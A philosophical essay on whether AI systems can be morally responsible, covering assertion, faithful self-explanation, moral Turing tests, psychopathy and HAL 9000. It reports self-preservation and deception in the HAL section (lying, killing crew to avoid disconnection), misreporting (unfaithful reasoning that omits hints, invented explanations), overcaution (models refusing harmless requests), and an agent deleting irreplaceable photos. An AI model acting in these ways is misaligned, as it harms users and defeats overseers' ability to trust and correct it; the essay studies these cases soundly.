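*Decoding Symbols, Computing Signs by Info-Computational Processes in Cognitive Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2024) goes further and includes intelligent machinery among the agents that interpret signs. These agents range down to single cells that move towards or away from chemicals. Machines can probably interpret signs in this broad sense, but doing so brings them no nearer to blame. A stricter definition that requires a life like ours would exclude machines, but then we need a reason to think that responsibility requires interpretation in that sense. It is more useful to ask what commitments a system takes on when it uses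 a sign to tell somebody something.

### Assertion and its costs

The sentence about the boiler was fluent, but it was false, even if we grant that it referred to the boiler. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that reference does not solve this problem, and that philosophers should look at assertion, commitment and accountability instead. To assert something is to vouch for it. Someone who tells a colleague that the meeting is at three implies that she is in a position to know, and he can complain if she was guessing.

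A system might know this rule without being subject to it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on 12 models using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because the speaker vouches for the rain and then takes that back. The researchers turned 200 statements into sentences like Moore's, along with ordinary sentences and flat contradictions. They told each model that someone had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models judged that Moore's sentences made less sense than the ordinary ones but more than the contradictions, as people do.

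The researchers then changed the story so that Robin was reading the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adding a comment of her own. This makes the sentence sensible, because she is no longer vouching for what she reads. The models accepted it more often, by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. The same change made a difference of only 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences, so the models distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out.

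They didn't seem to do so by thinking about Robin's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked the models what they could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately asked what state a speaker might be in when she said each thing. The two sets of answers often didn't match, and reasoning made mismatches more frequent. Some models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. A philosophy student might also begin by recalling Moore, so the references to him are weak evidence for this conclusion. The mismatch is stronger evidence. Either way, the experiment tests knowledge of the rule, and a model could know the rule without being bound by it.

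In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a chatbot can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think that a model with only next-token training fails the first requirement, and that a model further trained for correctness may meet it. But such a model still can't be sanctioned, so in their view it can't assert anything. Champagne similarly thinks that a robot can be blamed only if it has "skin in the game".

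A speaker can make an assertion without risking any penalty. For example, a man makes an assertion when he leaves a false accusation in a letter to be opened after his death. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that their requirement concerns what kind of being he was, and that other people could have penalized him for a lie while he was alive. That reply seems right, and it also shifts attention from the penalty for a particular falsehood to the speaker's general ability to respond when others object.

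The tenant can't impose training as a sanction. Training might resemble one, because it makes answers that people disliked less likely in future, but the developer does the training for its own purposes, and the system that gave the answer may never change.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. In a joint activity, anyone who benefits from this respect owes it in return, because taking it without giving any back is free riding. So if chatbots respected us in this way, we would owe them respect. Almotahari thinks we owe them none, and infers that they lack discursive respect and so can't cooperate. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge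 as cooperative speakers do, so chatbots can't assert.

The argument relies on our confidence that we owe chatbots nothing, but someone could reason in the opposite direction. If a chatbot reliably adjusts its answers to what a user needs to know, perhaps we do owe it something. Or perhaps this disposition creates obligations only among beings who can be wronged. Assertion would then depend on being a moral patient, which is a surprising requirement for a speaker.

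On the other side, Almotahari quotes an argument by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller about airport announcements. If an employee asserts that a flight is boarding when she says so over a loudspeaker, why doesn't a computer assert it by playing the same words? Passengers learn the same thing in either case. Almotahari suggests that they may learn it from the computer as they learn the time from a clock, which doesn't assert anything. If the clock is wrong, we hold the person who was supposed to wind it responsible.

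In the boiler case, that person is the landlord. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) argues that even if models can't assert, some of their outputs may serve as *proxy assertions* when people have authorised or adopted them. The landlord put the chatbot there to answer his tenants' questions, so he has vouched for the boiler, and not having read the sentence doesn't excuse him. A proxy is harder to find for a general-purpose chatbot that answers strangers on every subject. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that proxies can't fill this gap and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots don't really speak, then, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. But a company that invites the public to ask its product anything has surely taken on some responsibility for the answers, even if it can't vouch for each one.

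Whether a chatbot could commit itself to a claim seems to depend more on how it responds to challenges than on what it stands to lose. A committed speaker defends her claim against bad objections, but withdraws it when the objections are good and then stops relying on it. The landlord's chatbot withdrew its claim at once, but it might have withdrawn a true claim just as quickly if the sister had sounded sure of herself. And unless someone corrects the system, it may tell the next tenant the same thing. A person who gave way to everyone who objected, then repeated the claim to the next person, would not be committed to it.

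### Explanations and what produced them

Besides a withdrawal, the sister wanted the chatbot's reasons, which is what answerability demands. Champagne objects that a robot can carry out a task according to one set of principles and report another. He quotes roboticists who found that the components that most increased people's trust in a robot weren't necessarily those that contributed most to its performance. The robot's report would then be like a press officer's explanation of why a company's directors closed a factory, given without having been at the meeting. Champagne also distinguishes reporting what goal one is pursuing from knowing why one pursues it, and he thinks that adding a commentary to a machine doesn't give it motives.

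The same network produces a language model's answer and its explanation, but that doesn't guarantee that the two are connected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from people, who explain addition that way, but it had learned to do the sum differently.

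Models that reason in writing before they answer might describe their reasons more accurately. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another study from 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and an honest account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

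These questions may have been too easy to show written reasoning at its best. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but when a task is so hard that the model has to write out its steps, the writing helps produce the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew this distinction later in 2025 and found that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning on the harder tasks. So written reasoning is sometimes part of the calculation and sometimes only an account given alongside it, and a reader can't always tell which.

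*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can detect their own internal states. Lindsey identified the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the network's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported one when nothing had been injected. Sometimes it reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the thought from its own text.

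Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on responsibility, because it concerned the model's intentions. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it could give a made-up reason for choosing it. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of what it had been about to do, which is roughly what we would want from an agent responsible for its actions, but that record was easy to forge.

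Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not hold for the systems of late 2026. The results still show that a fluent explanation isn't good evidence of what produced an answer.

### Do people do any better?

In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives a reason that wasn't the real one. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases don't observe the cause of their choice and instead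 give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

The comparison shows that an agent can be responsible without knowing why it acted. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant because of his accent but sincerely believes she did so because he lacked experience. Her mistake doesn't excuse her, and we may blame her for not having checked her explanation. If responsibility required accurate self-knowledge, we would have to excuse a great many people. So the experiments on hints and sums can't by themselves show that language models aren't responsible agents.

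But Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as when a man hits his neighbour over a parking space. The shoppers had no idea that position could matter. The hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, were written out in the question and were the sort of thing that would lead someone to change an answer. A student who copied from an answer sheet on her desk and then handed in two pages of working couldn't defend herself by citing the shoppers' mistake about why they chose their stockings.

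People can also be held to the reasons they give, even invented ones. If the manager says she chose on experience, her colleagues can point out that she hired someone with less of it last month. She may be embarrassed, look at her other decisions and start to act on the reason she claimed to have, so that a confabulated explanation becomes a commitment. A chatbot may concede a similar inconsistency in one conversation and carry nothing over to the next, unless its developers have given it a memory or retrained it.

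The comparison with people also assumes that there were real reasons, which the explanation got wrong. The manager had a reason, though it was a bad one and she didn't know about it. The landlord's chatbot told the sister that it had misread an inspection record, but there was no record. An engineer could test whether it had any reason for calling the boiler safe by giving it a record of a failed inspection, then a record of a pass, then none, and seeing whether the answer changed. If it called the boiler safe every time, the answer didn't reflect any judgment about the evidence, and on Smith's view the system would have nothing to answer for. If the answer changed as it should, the system would at least be treating evidence of danger as a reason for caution, however it explained itself afterwards.

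## The moral Turing test: how much moral competence is enough?

A chatbot that becomes more cautious when a boiler has failed its inspection is responding to one reason. *Moral competence* is the broader ability to recognise moral considerations of every sort, weigh them against each other and act on them. Nobody is perfectly competent, so if responsibility requires moral competence, it must require only a certain amount. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a test of whether a machine has as much as a person.

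### Passing for a moral person

"Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" limits Turing's test to conversations about morality. A judge questions a person and a machine about right and wrong, and the machine passes if she can't tell which is which. She doesn't need a theory of ethics. A utilitarian and a Catholic may disagree about euthanasia, but either could notice if one speaker discussed it in a way no human would.

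Talking about morality is only part of being moral, so Allen and his colleagues also considered giving the judge anonymous descriptions of what the person and the machine had done. In either version of the test, a machine could fail by being too good. If one of the two always hands back extra change, the judge may guess that it isn't the human. They therefore suggested a *comparative* test, in which the judge says which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person.

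They noticed that this test might be too easy. A machine could pass despite occasionally doing something appalling, if it behaved well enough the rest of the time to keep its overall rating up. One remedy would be to require it to do no worse than the person in any single comparison. Even then, the person may be a poor standard, since we tolerate lapses in each other that we wouldn't want engineers to build into a machine.

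These are reasonable worries about whether a machine is good enough to use, but whether it is responsible is a different question. A landlord who lies to his tenants about the boiler would do badly in a moral comparison with almost anyone, yet he is the sort of person we blame. He can see why the lie is wrong, and a test of responsibility should look for that ability and ignore whether he is honest.

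In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn argues that passing the test is sufficient for a machine to count as acting morally, though a machine that fails might also be acting morally. Parthemore and Whitby think a pass-or-fail test of responsibility would be "grossly unethical", because people would draw far too many conclusions from a single failure. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has seriously proposed such a general test for humans.

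This objection is strongest when whoever fails the test can be wronged. If people decide that a woman isn't a responsible agent, they may stop listening to her explanations and start managing her instead of arguing with her. A machine that nobody can wrong would lose nothing by failing. The greater danger with such a machine is a false pass, because the company that built it could then blame the machine. Bohn's version avoids part of the problem, since failing it doesn't justify any conclusion, but it doesn't prevent false passes.

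### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, reported what they believed was the first systematic attempt at either version. They used ten short descriptions of bad behaviour. Five described moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five described acts that only broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters chose the best student answer for each. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers used its first answer to each.

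They then recruited adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 299 who finished the survey, 286 passed the attention and comprehension checks. They read the answers in pairs and said, for example, which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. Nobody had told them that a computer had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed. Afterwards the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked the participants to pick it out.

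The participants rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students, and agreed with it more. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. Its lead was small but consistent, with a median of 1.4 on a scale where 0 meant no overall preference and 10 meant preferring GPT-4 in all ten pairs.

GPT-4 failed the original test because 80% of participants identified its answers more than half the time. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that participants recognized the answers by their quality, a flaw in the test that Allen and his colleagues had foreseen. But when participants explained how the answers differed, they most often mentioned word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority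 of LLMs*, a published reply, argues that style also explains why people preferred GPT-4's answers.

The experiment compared finished paragraphs, so judges could not ask follow-up questions, and it did not test how GPT-4 acts. It is good evidence that by 2023 a machine could explain why armed robbery is wrong at least as well as a bright first-year student. But most people who commit armed robbery could probably explain this too, so it is a low standard for moral competence.

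*A moral Turing test* (2026) showed 153 people how humans and older models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family answered a well-known set of dilemmas. People are usually more willing to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five than to push someone in front of it to save the five. The models' answers followed the same pattern, which a model could have learned from human writing even without understanding why pushing someone might be worse.

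### Good verdicts and good reasons

Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. We can't tell him from an honest shopkeeper by the change he gives, but he would have no reason not to cheat a child if it became profitable and safe.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues made a similar distinction in a 2026 *Nature* paper on how to evaluate language models. They define *moral performance* as producing morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence* as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning from its training data without doing any, which they call the *facsimile problem*. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues point out in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) that a system could likewise predict perfectly what people will write in a maths exam, including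 their mistakes, without being able to do maths.

One way to detect a facsimile is to ask about a case that few people have probably written about. One of the group's examples, mentioned in the UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of co-author Joshua May's university, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Another way is to change one detail at a time. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but a competent agent should judge the lie less harshly if you are planning her surprise party, and its answer shouldn't depend on whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Some models fail an even simpler check, and have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

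Researchers can also examine the reasoning itself, but few have. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most tested whether models matched human judgments on carefully prepared cases. According to *Position* (2026), which builds on that survey, papers that examined models' justifications generally didn't test whether the justifications supported the decisions. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds that tracing a model's internal workings can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important facts. It proposes challenging each step of the argument instead. If one step is that a patient's refusal settles the matter, for instance, we could ask the model what follows if her doctor had misinformed her. This would expose someone who had memorized a conclusion, but a skilled enough debater could answer well without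 believing the argument.

All these tests concern what produces an agent's answers, and an agent could pass them without caring about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of moral competence that also requires motivation, concern for others and responsibility, and says that current models lack it. Because this sense includes responsibility, we can't use it to decide who is responsible without already knowing the answer. Whether responsibility requires concern for others is still an open question, and the best evidence on it comes from psychopaths.

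### What recent evaluations have found

Kilov and colleagues divided moral reasoning into five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, saying why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what else one would need to know. They gave 12 published scenarios to six language models and to members of the public, and 590 people compared the answers. Every model did at least as well as the public on all five abilities. Even the largest lead, GPT-4o's at spotting relevant features, amounts to judges preferring its answer only about 58% of the time.

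The published scenarios left out almost everything irrelevant, which made it much easier to identify the facts that mattered. When Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. A carer visiting an old woman needs the same skill to notice, without being told, the unopened letters from the bank among everything else in the house.

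Later models seem much better at this. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant material to 1,000 cases and asked eight models to list the relevant features with and without the additions. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This shows that the additions didn't distract the models, though a model that missed the same bank letters both times would also have looked stable.

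*MoReBench* pairs moral dilemmas with checklists, written by philosophers, of the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models' analyses covered roughly 70% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison was unfair because the models had written analyses while the philosophers had written checklists. When they asked models to write checklists too, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and models generally added more points than they left out. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than sceptics had thought.

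One of Zhu and Lazar's results makes me doubt how much a checklist measures. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the two models wrote analyses, LLaMA scored 54% and Gemini 72%. Apparently even weak models can list considerations easily, and stronger models do better only when they have to put those considerations together. Zhu and Lazar accept that putting them together is a separate ability.

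Consistency is still a weakness. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the morals of fables. The best models contradicted their own answers in about 20% of cases when the question framed the choice differently. Models that reason before answering did no better. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the figure may be out of date.

The greatest gap in the evidence is about how models act. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar, 2026) distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). Lazar thinks models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, but says his group has mostly studied analytical competence. When the group tested how models treated people who wanted help getting round unjust or absurd rules, OpenAI's models refused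 nearly as often as they refused harmful requests. Grok, from xAI, was willing to help with the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones, though both companies' models could presumably have explained well when people should break rules.

### Children and the insane

Societies already have to decide how much competence is enough for human beings. Developmental psychologists have found that children of three or four say hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking out of turn would then be fine. So the five-year-old who threw the stone probably knew that it would have been wrong even with an adult's permission. If he still isn't fully to blame, this knowledge isn't enough for full responsibility. He may not have grasped how badly a stone can injure someone, or may not have been able to stop himself when he was angry.

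In England and Wales, nobody can prosecute a child under ten. Until 1998, the prosecution also had to prove that a child aged ten to thirteen knew the act was seriously wrong, and not just naughty. That rule required courts to assess how well each child understood the act, whereas the age limit depends only on the child's age. Age is a crude guide to competence, but the limit is predictable and the same for everyone, and courts can apply it without testing each child. This partly supports Parthemore and Whitby, because the law draws a sharp line without providing a general test of moral agency.

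The best-known legal rule on insanity comes from the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who in 1843 killed the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. M'Naghten believed the Tories were persecuting him. A jury acquitted him, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that everyone is presumed sane, but that a defendant is excused if a disease of the mind so impaired his reason that he didn't know what he was doing, or didn't know it was wrong.

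Lawyers illustrate the first half of the rule with a man who strangles his wife while believing he is squeezing a lemon. The second half is narrower than it sounds, because an English court held in 1952 that "wrong" meant against the law. The defendant, a man called Windle, had given his suicidal wife a hundred aspirins and told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. He plainly knew that what he had done was illegal, so his mental illness didn't excuse him.

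The M'Naghten rule requires little moral knowledge. A defendant only has to know what he is doing and that it is wrong, but ignorance of either excuses him. The rule also applies to a particular act. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free some space on a family's computer, and it deletes the only photographs of a dead grandmother. The agent might say, if asked, that destroying such photographs is wrong, and still have treated these only as large files. Its general moral knowledge wouldn't show that it knew what it was doing when it deleted them.

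The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 set a higher standard of competence for criminal responsibility. It excuses a mentally ill defendant who lacked "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to make it conform to the law. Appreciating that an act is wrong seems to require more than knowing it, and a defendant who fully understood that his act was wrong could still be excused if he couldn't control himself.

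### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are typically callous, manipulative and impulsive, and feel little remorse. Yet many can state moral rules perfectly well and would probably pass a moral Turing test. A psychopath who has emptied his grandmother's bank account can explain that stealing from old people is wrong, and may do so movingly when he has something to gain.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a psychopath understands what he is saying when he calls an act wrong. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair asked psychopaths in secure hospitals about acts such as hitting and talking in class, using the same questions psychologists ask children. To Blair's surprise, they didn't draw the usual distinction, and said that both kinds of act would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. They may have wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that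 temptation by telling prisoners how many of the acts other people considered wrong regardless of the rules, and asking them to pick out which ones. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest.

The law usually treats psychopaths as responsible. Under the Model Penal Code, an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated crime or antisocial conduct doesn't count as a mental disease. Philosophers are divided. Neil Levy argued in 2007 that psychopaths aren't responsible because they don't grasp the difference between harming someone and breaking a convention, though the 2012 experiment weakens his evidence. Heidi Maibom has argued that indifference to other people is what makes psychopaths bad, so it can hardly excuse them. Shoemaker thinks they deserve disdain but aren't accountable.

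If psychopaths are fully responsible, an agent can be responsible without caring about anyone, as long as it knows what it is doing and could do otherwise. If they aren't, no amount of skill at stating and weighing moral considerations makes an agent accountable, and nearly all evaluations of language models have measured the wrong thing. I find Maibom's view more persuasive for a psychopath who plans a theft carefully than for one who has never been able to see another person's distress as a reason for anything.

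Aharoni and colleagues compare language models with psychopaths. The comparison is useful because both may talk well about morality without concern for anyone. But a psychopath who robs his grandmother hates being robbed himself, so he knows from his own case what he is doing to her, while a language model may have no comparable experience. The model may still behave better than he does, if its training makes it refuse to help with such a robbery even though it doesn't care about the victim.

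### Three ways to set the bar

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the moral agency of artificial systems as "more of a sliding scale rather than a Boolean value". But we still need a threshold for blame, and if blame depends on several abilities, we also have to decide how to combine them.

Suppose two artificial agents look after an old man's money. We score each on four capacities, using invented numbers, and set the threshold at 0.6.

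| Capacity | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Weighing them | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Explaining its judgment | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Acting on its judgment | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.65 |

When the old man's nephew asks for a large "loan", A sees at once that the nephew is taking advantage of his uncle and explains very well why nobody should send the money, but then sends it. B takes longer to become suspicious and explains itself clumsily, but it usually does what it has decided is right.

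Averaging the scores can't be the right rule. Both agents would pass, with A ahead, but A would still average 0.69 if its score for acting on its judgment were zero. An agent could therefore count as morally competent even if its moral judgments had no effect on what it did. Robert Hare's checklist, the standard measure of psychopathy, also adds up scores. It rates 20 traits from 0 to 2, and the usual cut-off in North America is 30 out of 40. Someone could reach the cut-off with a score of 0 for lack of remorse, which is tolerable in a diagnosis but would be odd in a rule about whom to blame.

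If every capacity must meet the threshold, A fails and B passes, which seems a better result. The M'Naghten rule works this way, because a defendant has to know both what he is doing and that it is wrong. But under such a strict rule, one mistaken test result is enough to fail an agent. If an agent is good enough on all four capacities, and each test has a one in ten chance of failing it by mistake, it will pass all four only about 66% of the time. Adding more capacities would lower that rate and also exclude more people, since most of us are bad at something.

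The strict rule also requires us to know why an agent scores low. A burglar who knows that burglary is wrong but regularly does it anyway would score very badly on acting on his judgment, yet he is as blameworthy as anyone. Responsibility depends on the ability to act on one's judgment, and how often an agent does so is only evidence of that ability. A's score of 0.2 excuses it if it can't stop itself from sending the money, but not if it could stop and doesn't bother. Much of the argument about psychopaths is about whether they are unable to act on their moral judgment or just don't.

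The last option is to set the bar domain by domain. An agent would then be responsible for a type of conduct if it cleared the bar on every capacity required for it. Advising the old man takes the first three capacities, and managing his account takes all four. So A could be responsible for its advice but not for the transfers, while B could be responsible for both. People already treat each other this way to some extent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a woman with dementia may be able to decide where to live but not whether to sell her shares. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues found in 2009 that adolescents of about sixteen reason as well as adults when they have time to think, but their self-control and resistance to pressure take longer to mature. They argued that the law could reasonably let adolescents of that age make their own medical decisions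 and still punish them less severely than adults.

Judging moral competence by domain suits language models better than a single verdict would, because their abilities are so uneven. A model doesn't get credit for acting well just because it writes well about ethics, and one that gives good advice isn't dismissed because it manages money badly. The difficulty is deciding how broad a domain is. If a woman handles her sister's money honestly, we can expect her to handle her brother's honestly too. But Lazar reports that models' preferences are less coherent on subjects further from their training. If a model gives opposite answers to the same question in two formats, we would have to treat each format as a separate domain, and a pass in one would tell us almost nothing about the next conversation. It would be more sensible to say that the model isn't yet competent enough on questions of that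 kind.

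## HAL 9000: intention, control and having been programmed

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), seems too capable to be excused as incompetent. It runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and plays chess with the crew. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are hibernating. HAL reports that part of the antenna is about to fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Frank while he is outside the ship, switches off the sleeping men's life support, and refuses to let Dave back in. Dave gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece while it tells him that it is afraid.

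In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL breaks down because its orders to hide the real purpose of the voyage from Dave and Frank conflict with its programming to be truthful. The science fiction magazine Reactor points out that killing the astronauts would remove HAL's need to lie to them.

### A guilty mind

Daniel Dennett considered whether this was murder in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), a chapter that MIT Press reprinted in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* He begins with a 1981 accident in a Japanese factory, where a robot arm pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. The arm had malfunctioned, and the repairman hadn't shut it down properly. This wasn't murder, because murder requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. The definition that Dennett quotes covers purposes, beliefs and negligence, but doesn't mention remorse or any other feeling. A lack of emotion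 doesn't excuse a cold-blooded murderer, so it wouldn't excuse a computer either.

Dennett is willing to say that computers have simple purposes and beliefs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, Dennett gave Deep Blue the credit, because its designers hadn't found the winning moves and wouldn't have dared to play some of them. Kasparov's teachers helped him too, but they don't get the credit for winning his games. Still, Deep Blue couldn't do anything blameworthy, because it couldn't even consider cheating.

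Dennett thinks a morally responsible agent also needs *higher-order intentionality*, which means having beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. HAL's belief that the antenna will fail is first-order. If HAL wants Dave to believe it too, that desire is second-order, because it is about a belief. Deep Blue had very little higher-order intentionality. It avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had built in that rule. It couldn't notice a bad habit in its own play and try to break it. There is good reason to think that responsibility requires the ability to examine one's own aims, because an agent without it can't be persuaded to give them up.

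HAL seems to have higher-order intentionality. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like the antenna fault, so it notices that something is new as well as reacting to it. It complains that it can't get rid of a suspicion about the mission. As Dave comes to disconnect it, HAL assures him of its enthusiasm, and Dennett observes that only a being that could mean this could say it insincerely. A chatbot can now produce all three remarks, so they are weaker evidence than they were when Dennett wrote in 1997. HAL's conduct is better evidence, because it had to work out what the astronauts were planning and keep them from realising that it knew.

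Even so, HAL might have an excuse. A 1996 draft of Dennett's chapter suggests that HAL's design could include states that work like emotions, by shifting its attention and changing its priorities. If the stress of the mission had thrown these out of balance, Dennett would accept a plea of diminished responsibility, as he would for a human being. The conflicting orders would help to excuse HAL if the conflict had damaged its ability to think. They would not justify the killings, just as a diplomat who has to keep a secret from his friends may not shoot them to avoid lying.

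HAL's lawyer could also plead self-defence, because the astronauts were planning to disconnect it. This defence might cover HAL's actions against Frank and Dave, if disconnection is anything like death, but it is much harder to extend to the three men who were asleep.

In the draft, Dennett also considers brainwashing. According to Clarke, HAL's makers trained it for its mission, and Dennett asks when training stops making an agent more responsible and starts making it less so. He answers that a responsible agent can still think for itself after its training, meaning that new evidence and good arguments can change its mind. He finds little evidence that HAL had lost this ability apart from its mistake about the antenna, and he doesn't think the mistake proves much, because any computer that takes shortcuts through a problem too large to search completely will sometimes be wrong.

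### Frankfurt's two addicts

Harry Frankfurt, who invented the example of Jones and Black, argued in 1971 that one kind of higher-order desire is especially important: a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. He called this a *second-order volition* and illustrated it with two drug addicts who both have an irresistible craving. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. The other is happy to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. The unwilling addict acts against his second-order volition, so he doesn't take the drug of his own free will. The willing addict may be responsible for taking it, even though he couldn't have stopped himself, because he has made the craving his own. Frankfurt calls a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on a *wanton*, and he counts animals and very young children as wantons.

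HAL wants to tell the truth, keep the secret and complete the mission. When it refuses to open the doors, it tells Dave that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. This suggests that HAL, like the willing addict, endorses the desire it acts on. If so, it could be responsible on Frankfurt's view even if its programming made the killings inevitable. But Clarke compares HAL to a neurotic who can't observe his own symptoms. An agent that can't see a conflict between its desires can't endorse one over the other, so Clarke's HAL might be closer to a wanton.

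Programmed agents also raise a difficulty for Frankfurt's view. An engineer who can give HAL a desire to protect the mission can presumably also give it a desire to act on that desire. It isn't obvious why programming the second desire would make HAL responsible if programming the first didn't. Frankfurt thought the origin of these desires was irrelevant, but John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza disagreed.

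### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires *guidance control*. An agent has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is the way the action comes about, such as by ordinary deliberation or by an irresistible urge.

We can test whether a mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive by keeping it the same and imagining different reasons.

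- The agent has to be *receptive* to reasons. Across a range of situations, it must recognise good reasons to act differently, in a pattern that makes sense, and some of these must be moral reasons.
- It has to be *reactive* to reasons. In at least one situation where there is a good reason to act differently, it must act differently for that reason.

The second requirement is deliberately much weaker than the first. A thief who knows he shouldn't steal from his neighbour, and steals anyway, is not reacting to a reason he recognises. He is still responsible if he would have stopped for some good reason, such as seeing that the neighbour was at home with a shotgun. Fischer and Ravizza think this shows he can react to reasons in general, including the ones he ignored.

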